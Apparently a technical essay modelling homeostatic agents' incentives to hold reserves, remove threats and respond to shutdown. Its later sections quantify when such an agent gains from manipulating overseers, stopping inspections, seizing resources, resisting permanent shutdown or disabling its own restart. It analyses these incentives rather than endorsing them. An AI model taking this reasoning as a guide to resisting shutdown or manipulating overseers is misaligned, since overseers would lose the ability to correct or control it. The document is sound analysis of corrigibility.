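For large b this is a power law with exponent a. The tail is long because ν may be close to zero, in which case outages hardly ever end. With a = 1.5 and β = 1 day, the expected outage length is again 2 days, but the best reserve at k = 0.000001 is 463 days' supply.

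The table gives the best reserve, in days' supply, for λ = 0.01, c = 1 and a mean outage of 2 days throughout.

| Holding cost k | Always exactly 2 days | Exponential | Power law | Exponential, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 9.2 | 14.4 | 20.5 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 18.4 | 309 | 463 |

An agent that starts out unsure of the rate needs a smaller reserve as it experiences more outages. Each completed outage adds 1 to a and its length to β. After ten outages averaging 2 days, the best reserve at the lowest holding cost falls from 463 days to about 26. After a hundred it is about 19, close to the 18.4 of an agent that knows the rate. But at this λ ten outages take nearly three years and a hundred take 27, so for years the agent holds far more than it would if it knew the rate.

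Learning of this kind works only if outages are exponential. If they follow the power law but the agent is sure they are exponential, it will hold 18.4 days' supply when it needs 309, and its average cost will be nearly three times the minimum. The opposite mistake, holding 309 days' supply against exponential outages, wastes less than a fifth as much. An agent that gives each possibility an even chance therefore holds 195 days' supply, which is above the midpoint of the two amounts and ten times what it would hold if it were sure outages were exponential.

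A reserve can save at most 0.02 a day, so one that takes more than that to maintain is worse than none. So b can't exceed 0.02/k, whatever pattern the outages follow, as long as they average 2 days. This limit is 20 days' supply at k = 0.001 and 20,000 days' supply (about 55 years) at k = 0.000001.

The ceiling depends on every day of shortage counting the same. If the loss from a shortage of y days is c·y² instead of c·y, so that each further day adds more loss than the one before, the agent facing exponential outages adds only 2.8 days to its reserve. The agent facing the power law expects an infinite loss however much it stores, because the average squared length of its outages is infinite. Real deviations have a worst value (a room can't get colder than the weather outside), so the real expected loss is finite, but the worst cases would still dominate it.

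### When uncertainty calls for no reserve

In a large and well-studied class of problems, uncertainty gives an agent no reason to hold a reserve.

Recall the noise model, in which a random disturbance w with mean zero and variance s follows every correction. Let x be the level relative to the set-point and a the agent's correction. The expected squared deviation is

$$\mathbb{E}(x+a+w)^2 = (x+a)^2 + s$$

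The variance adds to the loss but doesn't change which correction is best, so the agent should choose a = −x whether s is 0, 1 or 100. This property is called certainty equivalence, because the agent acts as if the disturbance were certain to take its average value. It also holds over many periods and with a quadratic penalty on effort, as long as the level responds linearly to actions and disturbances and nothing restricts the range of either. The agent would still benefit from insulation that lowered s, but the noise gives it no reason to aim above its set-point or to set anything aside.

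Certainty equivalence fails in the supply example because a stock can't fall below zero. If a larder could hold minus five dinners, the agent would run a deficit during an outage and make it up afterwards, so it would have no reason to fill the larder beforehand.

Unequal penalties for being above and below the set-point have a similar effect. Suppose the set-point is 20 °C, and the penalty is proportional to the deviation but nine times as large per degree below the set-point as per degree above it. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the agent does best to be too cold only a tenth of the time, so it aims for about 21.3 °C. With twice the noise, it aims for about 22.6 °C. The buffer here is a margin in the regulated variable itself, and the agent accepts being a little too warm on most days.

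Less obviously, the curvature of the cost can create a reserve. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, studied a consumer who divides wealth between today and an uncertain tomorrow. He distinguished risk aversion, which is how much someone dislikes uncertainty, from prudence, which is how strongly they prepare for it. If v is the utility of tomorrow's consumption, prudence is

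$$-\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

Risk makes the consumer save more only if marginal utility, v′, is convex, so that a bad outcome raises the value of an extra unit by more than an equally good outcome lowers it. With quadratic utility, v′ is a straight line and the two effects cancel, which gives certainty equivalence.

For a homeostatic agent below its set-point h*, let the cost of being at level x be (h* − x)^p, and write z = h* − x for the shortfall. Utility is minus the cost, so

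$$v = -z^p,\qquad v' = p\,z^{p-1},\qquad v'' = -p(p-1)\,z^{p-2},\qquad v''' = p(p-1)(p-2)\,z^{p-3}$$

and for p above 1,

$$-\frac{v'''}{v''} = \frac{p-2}{z}$$

Prudence is therefore positive only if p exceeds 2. It is zero at p = 2 and negative between 1 and 2. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, equals (p − 1)/z, which is positive whenever p exceeds 1. So an agent with p = 1.5 dislikes risk but saves less when it faces risk.

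For example, suppose an agent needs 10 units of food today and 10 tomorrow but has only 16, and food keeps overnight. Without risk, it goes 2 units short each day for any p above 1. Now suppose tomorrow's food is equally likely to be one unit more or one unit less than planned. At p = 2, the agent keeps the same plan. At p = 3, it goes 2.125 units short today to carry an extra 0.125 into tomorrow. At p = 1.5, it eats about 0.06 more today than it would without the risk.

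Kimball's approximation for small risks gives the same answer at p = 3. The extra wealth that would make up for a risk is roughly prudence times half the variance, here ½ × ½ = 0.25. The agent behaves as if it were going to lose 0.25 units tomorrow, and it spreads that loss evenly over the two days.

This motive applies only to agents below their set-point. Above the set-point its sign reverses, and an agent with p above 2 guards more against overshooting. If the agent can choose its level freely and the noise is symmetric, it aims exactly at the set-point for any p above 1, because the risks of overshooting and undershooting balance. A designer who picks the exponent in the drive function therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how the agent will save when supplies are short.

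### Machines that break down

The supply example makes the generous assumption that the larder refills for free. The best-known model of a reserve with a limited refill rate describes a factory. A machine makes a single product at up to μ units a day, and customers take δ units a day. While running, the machine breaks down at rate λ, and repairs finish at rate ρ, so they take 1/ρ days on average. Each unit in stock costs k a day, and each unfilled order costs c a day until it is filled.

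As Ahmadi-Javid and Malhamé recount in *Optimality of a Hedging-Point Control Policy* (2011), Akella and Kumar proved in 1986 that the best policy for discounted costs depends on a critical stock level Z, called the hedging point. The machine runs at full capacity below Z, makes just enough to meet demand at Z, and stops above Z. Bielecki and Kumar extended the proof to long-run average costs in 1988.

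Gershwin (2007), in *Scheduling*, derives the level for average costs. In the notation used here,

$$q = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(\lambda+\rho)(\mu-\delta)},\qquad \eta = \frac{\rho}{\delta}-\frac{\lambda}{\mu-\delta},\qquad Z = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{q\,(k+c)}{k}$$

where q is the share of the time that the machine would be behind on its orders if it never built up any stock. The formula for Z applies when q is greater than k/(k + c). Otherwise Z is zero.

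Bielecki and Kumar (1988) study that last case in *Optimality of Zero-Inventory Policies for Unreliable Manufacturing Systems*. They prove that for some parameter values, holding no stock is exactly optimal even though the machine fails at random. They acknowledge that this may be surprising, since people usually justify inventories as buffers against uncertainty and infer that any uncertainty calls for some stock. But a unit in stock costs money every day, and it helps only on days when the machine would otherwise be behind. With Gershwin's sample values (μ = 1, δ = 0.7, λ = 0.01, ρ = 0.09), the machine without stock would be behind a third of the time. Zero stock is then best whenever a late unit costs no more than twice as much as a stored one.

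Gershwin's sample costs are far from that range, with c ten times k, and the hedging point Z is 13.6 units, or about 19 days of demand. Z is also very sensitive to the failure rate. Doubling λ to 0.02 raises Z to 31, and Z reaches 78 at λ = 0.03 and about 1,250 at λ = 0.038. In the supply example, doubling λ never adds more than 1.4 days to a reserve against exponential outages. The results differ because the stocks refill at different speeds. At λ just under 0.039, the machine can barely keep up with demand over the long run, so it often breaks down again before it has rebuilt the stock used during the last breakdown. A homeostatic agent with little spare income has the same problem, and it needs either a very large stock or a better income.

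The doctoral thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) surveys proofs that the critical-level policy still holds for machines with any number of working states and for demand that fluctuates randomly. The critical level may then depend on the current state of the machine or of demand, but there is still a level at which production pauses.

*Optimal Control of Failure-Prone Manufacturing Systems with Constant Repair Times* (2004) shows that a factory's best stock level is at least as high when repair times vary as when they are constant. The supply example is a partial exception. At k = 0.005, the best stock is 2 days' supply if outages last exactly 2 days, but only 1.4 days' supply if their lengths are exponentially distributed. This is because a missed day in the supply example is lost, while late orders in the factory pile up and cost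 more the longer the breakdown lasts.

Ahmadi-Javid and Malhamé consider an owner who cares only about keeping the running cost below a fixed limit. They minimise the long-run share of time during which the cost of stock or late orders exceeds that limit. The best policy is again a hedging point, but Z is now the limit divided by the holding cost. It doesn't depend on the failure rate, provided that the machine can keep up with demand on average. Stock below that level never breaches the limit, so it carries no penalty and the owner might as well hold as much of it as possible.

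This counts against the idea that a modest target makes an agent modest. With a limit of 0.01 a day, the owner holds 10 units at k = 0.001 and 10,000 at k = 0.000001. The owner holds those 10,000 units even if the machine hardly ever fails, whereas a cost minimiser would at least take into account that most of them never get used.

### When running out is fatal

In all these models, an agent that runs out suffers for a while and then recovers, but a starved animal or a robot with a dead battery may not recover. Actuaries have a theory for such shortfalls, because an insurer that can't pay its claims goes out of business. The insurer starts with a reserve b and collects premiums at a steady rate, while claims of random size arrive at random times. Ruin happens if the reserve ever falls below zero. For an agent, supplies correspond to premiums and losses correspond to claims.

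Let λ be the rate at which losses arrive and Y the size of a loss. Suppose there is a positive number R for which

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{RY}-1\big] = (\text{income per day})\times R$$

By Lundberg's inequality, the probability ψ(b) of ever being ruined with a reserve of b is at most $e^{-Rb}$, so a moderately larger reserve makes ruin much less likely.

For exponential losses the exact probability is known, and Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, a set of lecture notes, gives the formula. With losses of mean 1 and an income that exceeds expected losses by a fraction θ, called the loading,

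$$\psi(b) = \frac{1}{1+\theta}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\theta\,b}{1+\theta}\Big)$$

With 20 per cent loading, this is $e^{-b/6}/1.2$. A ruin risk of 1 per cent needs a reserve of 26.5 average losses, and a risk of one in a million needs 81.8. Each tenfold cut in the risk adds another 13.8. (One per cent is a realistic figure for insurers. Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, mentions that regulators may require solvency with a probability of, say, 99 per cent, though over a set period and not for ever.)

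The rate λ doesn't appear in Chen's formula, because income rises with it when the loading is fixed. To keep the risk of ruin to 1 per cent, the insurer needs a reserve of 14.9 when the loading is 40 per cent and 95.7 when it is 5 per cent. At zero loading, ruin is eventually certain whatever the reserve. An agent that can die of a shortage therefore has a reason to want both a reserve and more income than it uses.

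The best reserve grows slowly with the cost of ruin. If ruin costs L, and each unit of the initial reserve has a one-off cost that doesn't depend on L, the best reserve at 20 per cent loading grows as 6 ln L, measured in average losses. Multiplying L by a thousand therefore adds 41.4 average losses to the reserve. Only an agent that treats ruin as infinitely bad would always want a larger reserve, because each extra unit removes some risk.

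The insurer in this model has a chance of surviving for ever because it never stops collecting, so its reserve tends to grow without limit. If a homeostatic agent instead stops when its store reaches some maximum B, every loss has a probability of at least $e^{-B}$ of exceeding the whole store, and over an endless future one of them will. So if losses have no maximum size, an agent can't cap its store and also have a 99 per cent chance of surviving for ever. It can have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a limited period with a capped store, but the cap it needs depends on the length of that period.

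Heavy-tailed losses make matters much worse. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) explains that the classical theory no longer applies to them, because the average of $e^{RY}$ is infinite for every positive R. There is then no Lundberg bound. For a broad class of heavy-tailed losses called subexponential, the usual replacement, as given in *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019), is an approximation for large reserves. With losses of mean 1 it becomes

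$$\psi(b) \approx \frac{1}{\theta}\int_b^\infty P(Y>y)\,dy$$

The sum of two subexponential losses exceeds a very high level almost only when one of the losses exceeds that level by itself. Ruin therefore comes from a single enormous loss rather than a series of smaller ones, and a reserve helps only if it is larger than that loss.

With 20 per cent loading and power-law losses of mean 1 and exponent 1.5, the approximation gives ψ(b) ≈ 1.92/√b. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires a reserve of about 37,000 average losses, compared with 26.5 in the exponential case. Keeping it to one in a million requires 3.7 trillion, compared with 81.8. In the power-law case, each tenfold cut in the risk multiplies the required reserve by a hundred.

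An overdraft doesn't help much either. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) lets the reserve be negative for a while without immediate ruin, but assumes that ruin becomes certain as the deficit deepens. When losses are heavy-tailed and the reserve is large, the chance of ruin is nearly the same as without the overdraft, because a loss that exhausts a large reserve usually exceeds it by so much that ruin is nearly certain anyway.

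The 2026 paper also covers the case where the loss rate is unknown, by replacing the factor 1/θ with its average over the possible rates. Suppose income is 1.2 a day and the agent thinks losses of mean size 1 are equally likely to arrive at a rate of 0.9 or 1.1 a day. The factor is 3 at the lower rate and 11 at the higher, so it averages 7, compared with 5 if the rate is known to be 1. Under the power law above, this small uncertainty nearly doubles the reserve needed for a 1 per cent risk, to about 73,000.

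If the rate is above 1.2, the agent's expected losses exceed its income and ruin is certain. If the agent gives even a 2 per cent chance to such a rate, no reserve can bring its total risk of ruin down to 1 per cent. More income might, and so might removing the source of the losses.

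## Controlling the environment and removing threats

A reserve helps only once trouble has started, but an agent can also try to prevent the trouble. In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which is spending that makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which is spending that makes a loss less likely. A full larder is self-insurance against a snowed-in road. Paying for a snowplough or bribing the council to plough your road first is self-protection.

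*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that a more risk-averse agent buys more self-insurance, but not always more self-protection. The loss may happen despite self-protection, leaving the agent to bear both the loss and the price of the precaution. Self-protection therefore makes the worst case slightly worse, and a very risk-averse agent minds the worst case most.

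Suppose an outage would push a variable 10 units from its set-point. A precaution cuts the outage's probability by ten percentage points, but adds 0.9 units of deviation whether or not the outage happens. An agent that counts plain deviation always takes the precaution, because it prevents 1 unit of deviation on average and adds only 0.9. An agent that counts squared deviation takes it if the probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent (an expected penalty of 48 instead of 50), but refuses if it falls from 90 to 80 per cent (95 instead of 90). With cubed deviation, the agent refuses at 50 per cent too. Hofmann's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* finds the same pattern for people who can also save: greater risk aversion always raises self-insurance (reducing the size of a loss), but it raises self-protection (reducing the probability of a loss) only if the loss is improbable enough.

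Removing a threat completely differs from only reducing it, because the agent never suffers both the deviation it accepts to remove the threat and the loss itself. An agent whose penalty equals its deviation will accept a guaranteed deviation of up to 5 units to remove a 50 per cent chance of being 10 units off. The limit rises to 7.1 units if the penalty is the square of the deviation, and to 7.9 if it is the cube. A steeper penalty can therefore make an agent less interested in partly reducing a likely threat and more interested in eliminating it.

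### What ending the outages is worth

In the supply example, outages begin every 100 days and last 2 days on average, so an agent without a reserve loses 0.02 a day. With a discount rate r of 0.0001 a day, the weight of a future day halves about every 19 years. The discounted losses then total 0.02/0.0001 = 200, so the agent would accept up to 200 days of full deprivation to prevent all future outages.

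A reserve reduces that figure. With the best reserve at k = 0.001, the agent still loses 0.0066 a day, so removing the outages is worth 66 days of deprivation. Upkeep of the reserve accounts for 0.0046 of the daily loss and shortages for 0.002. If the outages ended, the agent could use up the reserve and stop maintaining it.

Easier storage weakens the motive further, but how much depends on how long outages can last. The table gives the value of ending all outages, measured in days of full deprivation, for an agent that already keeps the best reserve.

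| Holding cost k | Exponential outages | Power-law outages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no reserve pays) | 200 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 93 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 43 |
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 9 |

When storing food takes very few resources, an agent facing outages with exponentially distributed lengths would give up barely a meal to end them permanently. If the lengths follow a power law, it would still give up more than a week of meals, because no practical store of food covers the longest outages.

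A reserve also changes the value of partial protection. Without one, halving the number of outages is worth 100 days, exactly half of what ending them is worth. With the best reserve at k = 0.001, the cost per day is

$$C = 2k\Big(1+\ln\frac{\lambda c}{k}\Big)$$

as long as a reserve pays at all. Halving λ lowers this by only 0.0014, which is worth 14 days. Ending the other half of the outages is worth a further 52. An agent with a full larder therefore gains little from making outages somewhat rarer, since it has to keep the larder anyway. If it bothers with the threat at all, it has a reason to go the whole way.

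### Other agents as disturbances

The supply example counts only how often outages happen and how long they last, not what causes them. A snowed-in merchant, a merchant on strike and an overseer who cuts off a robot's power for a day to inspect it all count in the same way. An agent whose only set-point is its own supply has no reason to treat the overseer differently from the snow, except that people, unlike snow, respond to payment, threats and persuasion.

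Suppose overseers cause one outage in ten, or one every 1,000 days. For an agent with the best reserve at k = 0.001, stopping them is worth about 2 days of deprivation. The value is this small only while the other nine-tenths of the outages continue, because the reserve the agent keeps for those also covers most of the overseers' interruptions. Now suppose the agent has already removed every other cause of outages, including the weather and the merchant. Outages are then so rare that a reserve is no longer worth keeping. Each interruption by the overseers causes its full deprivation, and stopping them is worth 20 days, ten times as much as before.

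Overseers may also be useful to the agent. If they repair broken supply lines, outages might last an average of 2 days with them and 4 days without them. In that case, removing them would leave the agent with about 62 more days of deprivation, even though it would end their interruptions. The agent would still avoid 2 days of deprivation if it made them continue the repairs but stop the inspections. An agent that depends on its overseers therefore has a good reason to keep them around, but it can still benefit from manipulating them.

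Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a similar conclusion about trade. In their model, an agent trades and cooperates only while this brings in more than force or other means would. By contrast, Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation is useful for most goals, and Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

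Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a fully satisfied machine in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They use oxygen as an example of a preference that can be satisfied. A diver with failing equipment will fight to reach the surface, but few people stockpile canisters at home. In terms of the supply example, λ is practically zero for anyone on land, so a reserve isn't worth keeping. A sensible diver carries a spare supply, even though the preference for oxygen is just as satiable underwater. People at home are relaxed about oxygen because the atmosphere supplies it reliably, and they would be much less relaxed if a neighbour could cut off that supply.

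The supplement also argues that even a satisfied machine may regard humans as a source of threats, above all because they could build a rival superintelligence. That fits the supply example well, since a rival could cause new outages that outlast any larder. The supplement further claims that a machine with even one thing worth defending until the end of time would want all the universe's resources for defences. This needs qualifying for an agent that discounts the future. At r = 0.0001, even complete deprivation from today onwards has a discounted total of only 10,000 days, so no defence could be worth giving up more than that. But the limit applies only to what the agent gives up, so it doesn't restrain an agent that can take more resources without giving anything up.

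### Quieter ways to lower disturbance

Control over others competes with every other way of reducing deviation, including insulation and relocation. The agent's overall loss depends on the loss from a day's deprivation, c, and the rate of outages, λ, only through their product. Insulation that halves the harm done by each day without supply is therefore worth exactly as much as halving the number of outages, and the agent can do it without affecting anyone else. Moving to a place with half as many outages is worth the same 14 days to an agent with a reserve, minus the trouble of moving.

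Trade may be better still. If a firm can guarantee delivery whatever the weather, the agent will pay up to 0.0066 a day for the guarantee. If the firm charges 0.001, that fee is the agent's only daily loss, so its motive to remove the sources of outages drops from 66 days to 10. The fee adds up to 10 days over the agent's future, so if the agent could seize the firm's lorries for a total loss of less than that, say 5 days, it would do so instead, setting aside the risk that the seizure fails.

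Whether insurance helps a homeostatic agent depends on how the agent penalizes deviation from its setpoint. Suppose supply fails on one day in a hundred, and a fair insurer takes 0.01 units every day and delivers a full unit whenever supply fails. An agent that counts plain deviation gains nothing, because its expected penalty is 0.01 a day either way. With squared deviation, insurance cuts the expected penalty from 0.01 a day to 0.0001, because a hundred small shortfalls count for much less than one large one. The insurer has to deliver the good itself, since money is no help if nobody has any of the good to sell.

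All these methods reduce the benefit of gaining further control, but the objective alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. A planner with a single set-point picks whichever takes the least effort. If insulation and guaranteed delivery are easy to arrange and people are hard to manipulate, the planner will appear cooperative.

### The dark room

An agent can also withdraw from whatever disturbs it. Neuroscience theorists call this possibility the dark-room problem. Under Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise, meaning the improbability of their sensations under their own model of the world. Critics objected that such a creature ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist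 and a philosopher.

Friston distinguishes H(s), the average surprise of sensations alone, from H(s|m), their average surprise given the agent's model m. A dark room makes H(s) small, but it makes H(s|m) small only for an agent that expects to live in dark rooms, as cave animals do. Other creatures find the room surprising and leave. These expectations can be innate, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration and to low blood sugar as examples.

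Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this makes the theory true by definition, since a theorist can always credit an agent with whatever expectations fit its behaviour. Sun and Firestone develop this objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). If we leave a dark room because we predict that we won't linger there, they argue, then such predictions could explain any behaviour. They compare this explanation with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as either false or empty. They also take up the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that hunger doesn't obviously help explain why we leave, because someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier and then die, so the hunger comes as no surprise.

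Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that bodies come with optimistic predictions that evidence can't easily shift. An animal goes on expecting adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and looks for food to make the expectation true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues add in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises surprise over a long future has to learn about its surroundings, so it leaves the room even if this raises its prediction errors for a while.

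For a homeostatic agent most of this difficulty disappears. A set-point is a target, so an agent that forecasts its own starvation without the slightest error still counts every hungry day as a deviation. The expectation of adequate blood sugar in the reply by Van de Cruys and colleagues is a set-point in all but name. The charge of emptiness is serious for a theory that is supposed to explain poetry and rollercoasters, but much less so for a machine whose designer has written down its set-points, because one can check whether a given room meets them. (It matters that they stay written down. Van de Cruys and colleagues also describe a child who thinks of herself as good at maths, finds out that she isn't, and lowers her expectations. A machine that could lower its set-points like that might become quite content in an empty room.)

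An empty dark room is therefore a bad place for a homeostatic agent, but a well-stocked one may be ideal. Clark, the philosopher in the 2012 dialogue, grants that for some species the best policy may be to find the "dark (but nutrient-rich) place" and stay there. A machine with set-points only for energy and temperature would have no reason to leave such a place.

The hard part of withdrawing to a closed room is stocking it. Suppose the agent in the supply example gives up deliveries and lives on what it has stored. When the store runs out, the agent is fully deprived forever. To do as well as an agent that stays connected and keeps 4.6 days' supply in reserve, it needs about 50,000 days' supply, or 137 years' worth, even ignoring holding costs. At k = 0.000001, the holding cost of that store would start at 0.05 a day, which is more than an agent with no reserve loses to outages. A room with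 its own source of supply, such as solar panels, needs a far smaller store, but panels break and an isolated agent can't call anyone to fix them. Withdrawal may well take more resources than staying in touch with other people, so an agent that wants to be left alone may first have to take a lot from them.

The long-run reply only partly applies. In Seth and colleagues' formalism, the agent minimises a quantity that includes a term rewarding it for sampling states likely to change its beliefs. A plain homeostatic objective has no such term. The planner explores only as long as it expects the findings to lower its deviation by more than searching raises it, which may not be long in a reliable, well-stocked room.

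### What being switched off counts as

An agent withdraws most completely by shutting down. Whether a homeostatic agent prefers this depends on how its objective scores the time afterwards, as the noise model showed for an agent in perfect balance. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for idealised agents whose models of the world may assign the possible next observations a total probability below one. The missing probability is the chance of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. Such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that gave a reward of zero forever.

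The range of possible rewards then determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it has a better option if its rewards are never negative, but seeks death if they are all negative. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

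A homeostatic agent's rewards are the negatives of its deviations, so they are never above zero. Unless someone scores shutdown differently, being off is the best state the agent can reach. The table compares three ways of scoring shutdown for an agent in the supply example with no reserve and r = 0.0001, with all losses in days of full deprivation.

| How the time after shutdown counts | In balance: loss if on / off | During an outage: loss if on / off | Preference |
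|---|---|---|---|
| No deviation | 200 / 0 | 202 / 0 | Off, always |
| Full deprivation for ever | 200 / 10,000 | 202 / 10,000 | On, always |
| Present deviation for ever | 200 / 0 | 202 / 10,000 | Off in balance, on in an outage |

#### When off counts as zero

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately building machines with this preference, with shutdown as their only final goal. The designers would put the off-button out of the machine's reach, for example in a safe, and give it access in return for work. If the machine learned to crack the safe, it would turn itself off. One advantage is that such a machine is unlikely to engage in what they call entrenchment, because it can't act once it has shut down. In entrenchment, an agent that has already made its thousand paperclips keeps using resources to become more certain that it has made them.

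A homeostatic agent that scores shutdown as zero is a weaker version of this design. At k = 0.001, with its best reserve, its expected loss from continuing to run is 66, so it would accept a loss of 50 from doing a job in exchange for the off-button, but not a loss of 100.

The standard objection to shutdown-seekers, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that they will manipulate people into switching them off, perhaps by behaving badly. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this is a comparatively safe way to fail, since the designers can correct the setup and try again. They also suggest a slow shutdown that first takes away most of the machine's computing power, so that misbehaving would not get it shut down quickly. A machine might instead disempower people first in case its attempt to shut down failed, but they think trying to shut down right away would be more reliable.

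Goldstein and Robinson note that a machine seeking only temporary shutdown might set up defences to prevent people from disabling it permanently while it was off. A homeostatic agent with zero scoring instead has a reason to make restarting impossible, for instance by damaging its own hardware, because a restart would return it to outages and upkeep. This is a problem for an owner who wants to switch the machine off at night and on again in the morning.

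#### When off counts as deprivation

If time after shutdown counts as full deprivation, the incentive reverses and becomes much stronger. The agent with a reserve would accept a loss of up to about 9,900 to avoid certain and permanent shutdown. If its overseers had a one-in-a-million chance each day of switching it off for good, it could expect to run for about 2,700 years, yet it would still accept about 98 days of deprivation to remove that chance. It would accept 66 days to end every outage.

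A stockpile doesn't help an agent that has been switched off, because the agent can't draw on it. The remaining options are self-protection or, if the agent's objective counts a copy's deviations as its own, something like a backup copy.

Experience may make the agent slightly less afraid. Martin and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent exposed to a real risk of death grows more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives. Only its own death could give strong evidence that the environment is dangerous, and it can't learn from that. An overseer shouldn't rely on this effect, because an agent that carefully avoids the danger doesn't gain the same false confidence.

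The agent is indifferent between running and being off at some score between zero and full deprivation. For the agent with a reserve, that score is 0.0066 a day, exactly what it expects to lose by running. If outages become half as frequent, the expected loss falls to 0.0052 a day, and the agent wants to stay on. If they become more frequent, it wants to be off. The designer would have to adjust the score whenever the frequency of outages changed, and the agent's own estimates would have to match the designer's. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems that suggest this difficulty is general. They show that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do this.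 The same is true in the supply example, where both the 66 days and the 9,900 grow roughly in proportion to 1/r.

#### When the agent earns reward for reducing drive

The last row of the table describes an agent that earns reward for each fall in its drive. Suppose shutdown simply ends its rewards. Off is then worth zero. Staying on is worth

$$d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[d_{t+1}]$$

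by the identity that links drive reduction to deviation. The agent prefers to continue if its present deviation is larger than the discounted average of its future deviation. This is the same choice it would make if being switched off froze its deviation at the present value for ever.

When the agent is in balance, $d_0$ is zero, so it can only lose reward by running and prefers to be off. In the middle of an outage, it has a reason to stay on, because it has already been penalized for the rise in drive and will get the matching reward only if it is still running when supply returns. An overseer who wants a cooperative shutdown should therefore meet the agent's needs first. This advice no longer holds if the designer records shutdown differently. If drive is recorded as falling to zero when the power goes off, the agent gets the whole reward at that moment and always prefers to be off. If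 drive is recorded as jumping to its maximum, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown even when its needs are met.

The stakes are also far smaller than with the other two scores. In the supply example without a reserve, staying on is worth about −0.02 to an agent in balance and about +0.98 to an agent in an outage, on a scale where a full day's deprivation is a drive of 1. The agent in balance would prefer to be off, but it won't go to the switch if getting there takes even 0.03 units of effort.

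## How discounting and horizon length change the incentive

An agent that builds up a reserve gives something up now and recovers it gradually by avoiding later shortages. If the agent discounts the future heavily or has a short horizon, the reserve may therefore not be worth acquiring, even if storing it takes no effort.

### Impatience as a holding cost

Suppose a unit of reserve costs the agent C once, needs no upkeep, and has no value to the agent after the horizon T. To compare this price with the daily holding cost k in the supply example, spread it over the horizon as a constant daily charge with the same discounted total:

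$$k\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = \frac{C\,r}{1-e^{-rT}}$$

A bank uses the same formula to calculate loan repayments, with C as the sum borrowed and r as the interest rate. As r approaches zero, k approaches C/T. With an infinite horizon, k is Cr.

In the supply example, a reserve is worth buying only if k is below λc, which is 0.01. Let C = 1, so that buying a day's supply is as bad for the agent as a day without supply. An agent that doesn't discount buys a reserve only if its horizon is longer than 100 days. An agent with an infinite horizon buys one only if r is below 0.01, which is a discount factor above about 0.99 a day. If the agent discounts and also has a finite horizon, the horizon has to be longer than 100 days. At r = 0.005, for example, it has to be longer than 139 days.

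The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of the period it applies to. An agent with γ = 0.99 per hour has a discount rate of 0.24 a day and keeps no reserve, while an agent with γ = 0.99 per year is patient enough to keep a large one.

Beyond the threshold, the best reserve grows slowly as r falls. With an endless horizon, C = 1 and no upkeep, k equals r, so the best reserve against exponential outages is 4.6 days' supply at r = 0.001 and 18.4 days' at r = 0.000001. Upkeep adds to Cr, so if a stored unit needs upkeep of 0.001 a day, even a perfectly patient agent stops at 4.6 days' supply.

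The thresholds also depend on how easily the agent can acquire resources. At C = 0.01, a horizon of just over one day makes a reserve worthwhile. A horizon that keeps a less capable agent from stockpiling may therefore not stop a more capable one.

### Patience matters more for threats

Removing a threat is also a one-off investment, but its value responds to patience quite differently. For an agent that can't store anything, ending all outages saves 0.02 a day, which adds up to

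$$0.02\times\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{r}$$

The value of ending the outages, in days of deprivation avoided, approaches 0.02T as the discount rate r falls to zero, and 0.02/r as the horizon T grows. If the agent must accept 100 days of deprivation to end the outages, it does so only if T is above 5,000 days (almost 14 years) in the first case, or r is below 0.0002 per day in the second. Without discounting, making the horizon ten times as long makes ending the outages ten times as valuable, but adds only 4.6 days' supply to the reserve the agent needs if outage lengths are exponentially distributed.

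If the agent can store supplies, the value of ending outages depends on how much deprivation would remain despite storage. The table gives this value in days of full deprivation, assuming an infinite horizon.

| Discount rate r | No storage possible | Storage with upkeep of 0.001 a day | Storage bought once at C = 1 | Bought once, power-law outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
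| 0.0001 | 200 | 66 | 11 | 43 |
| 0.00001 | 2,000 | 661 | 16 | 200 |
| 0.000001 | 20,000 | 6,605 | 20 | 928 |

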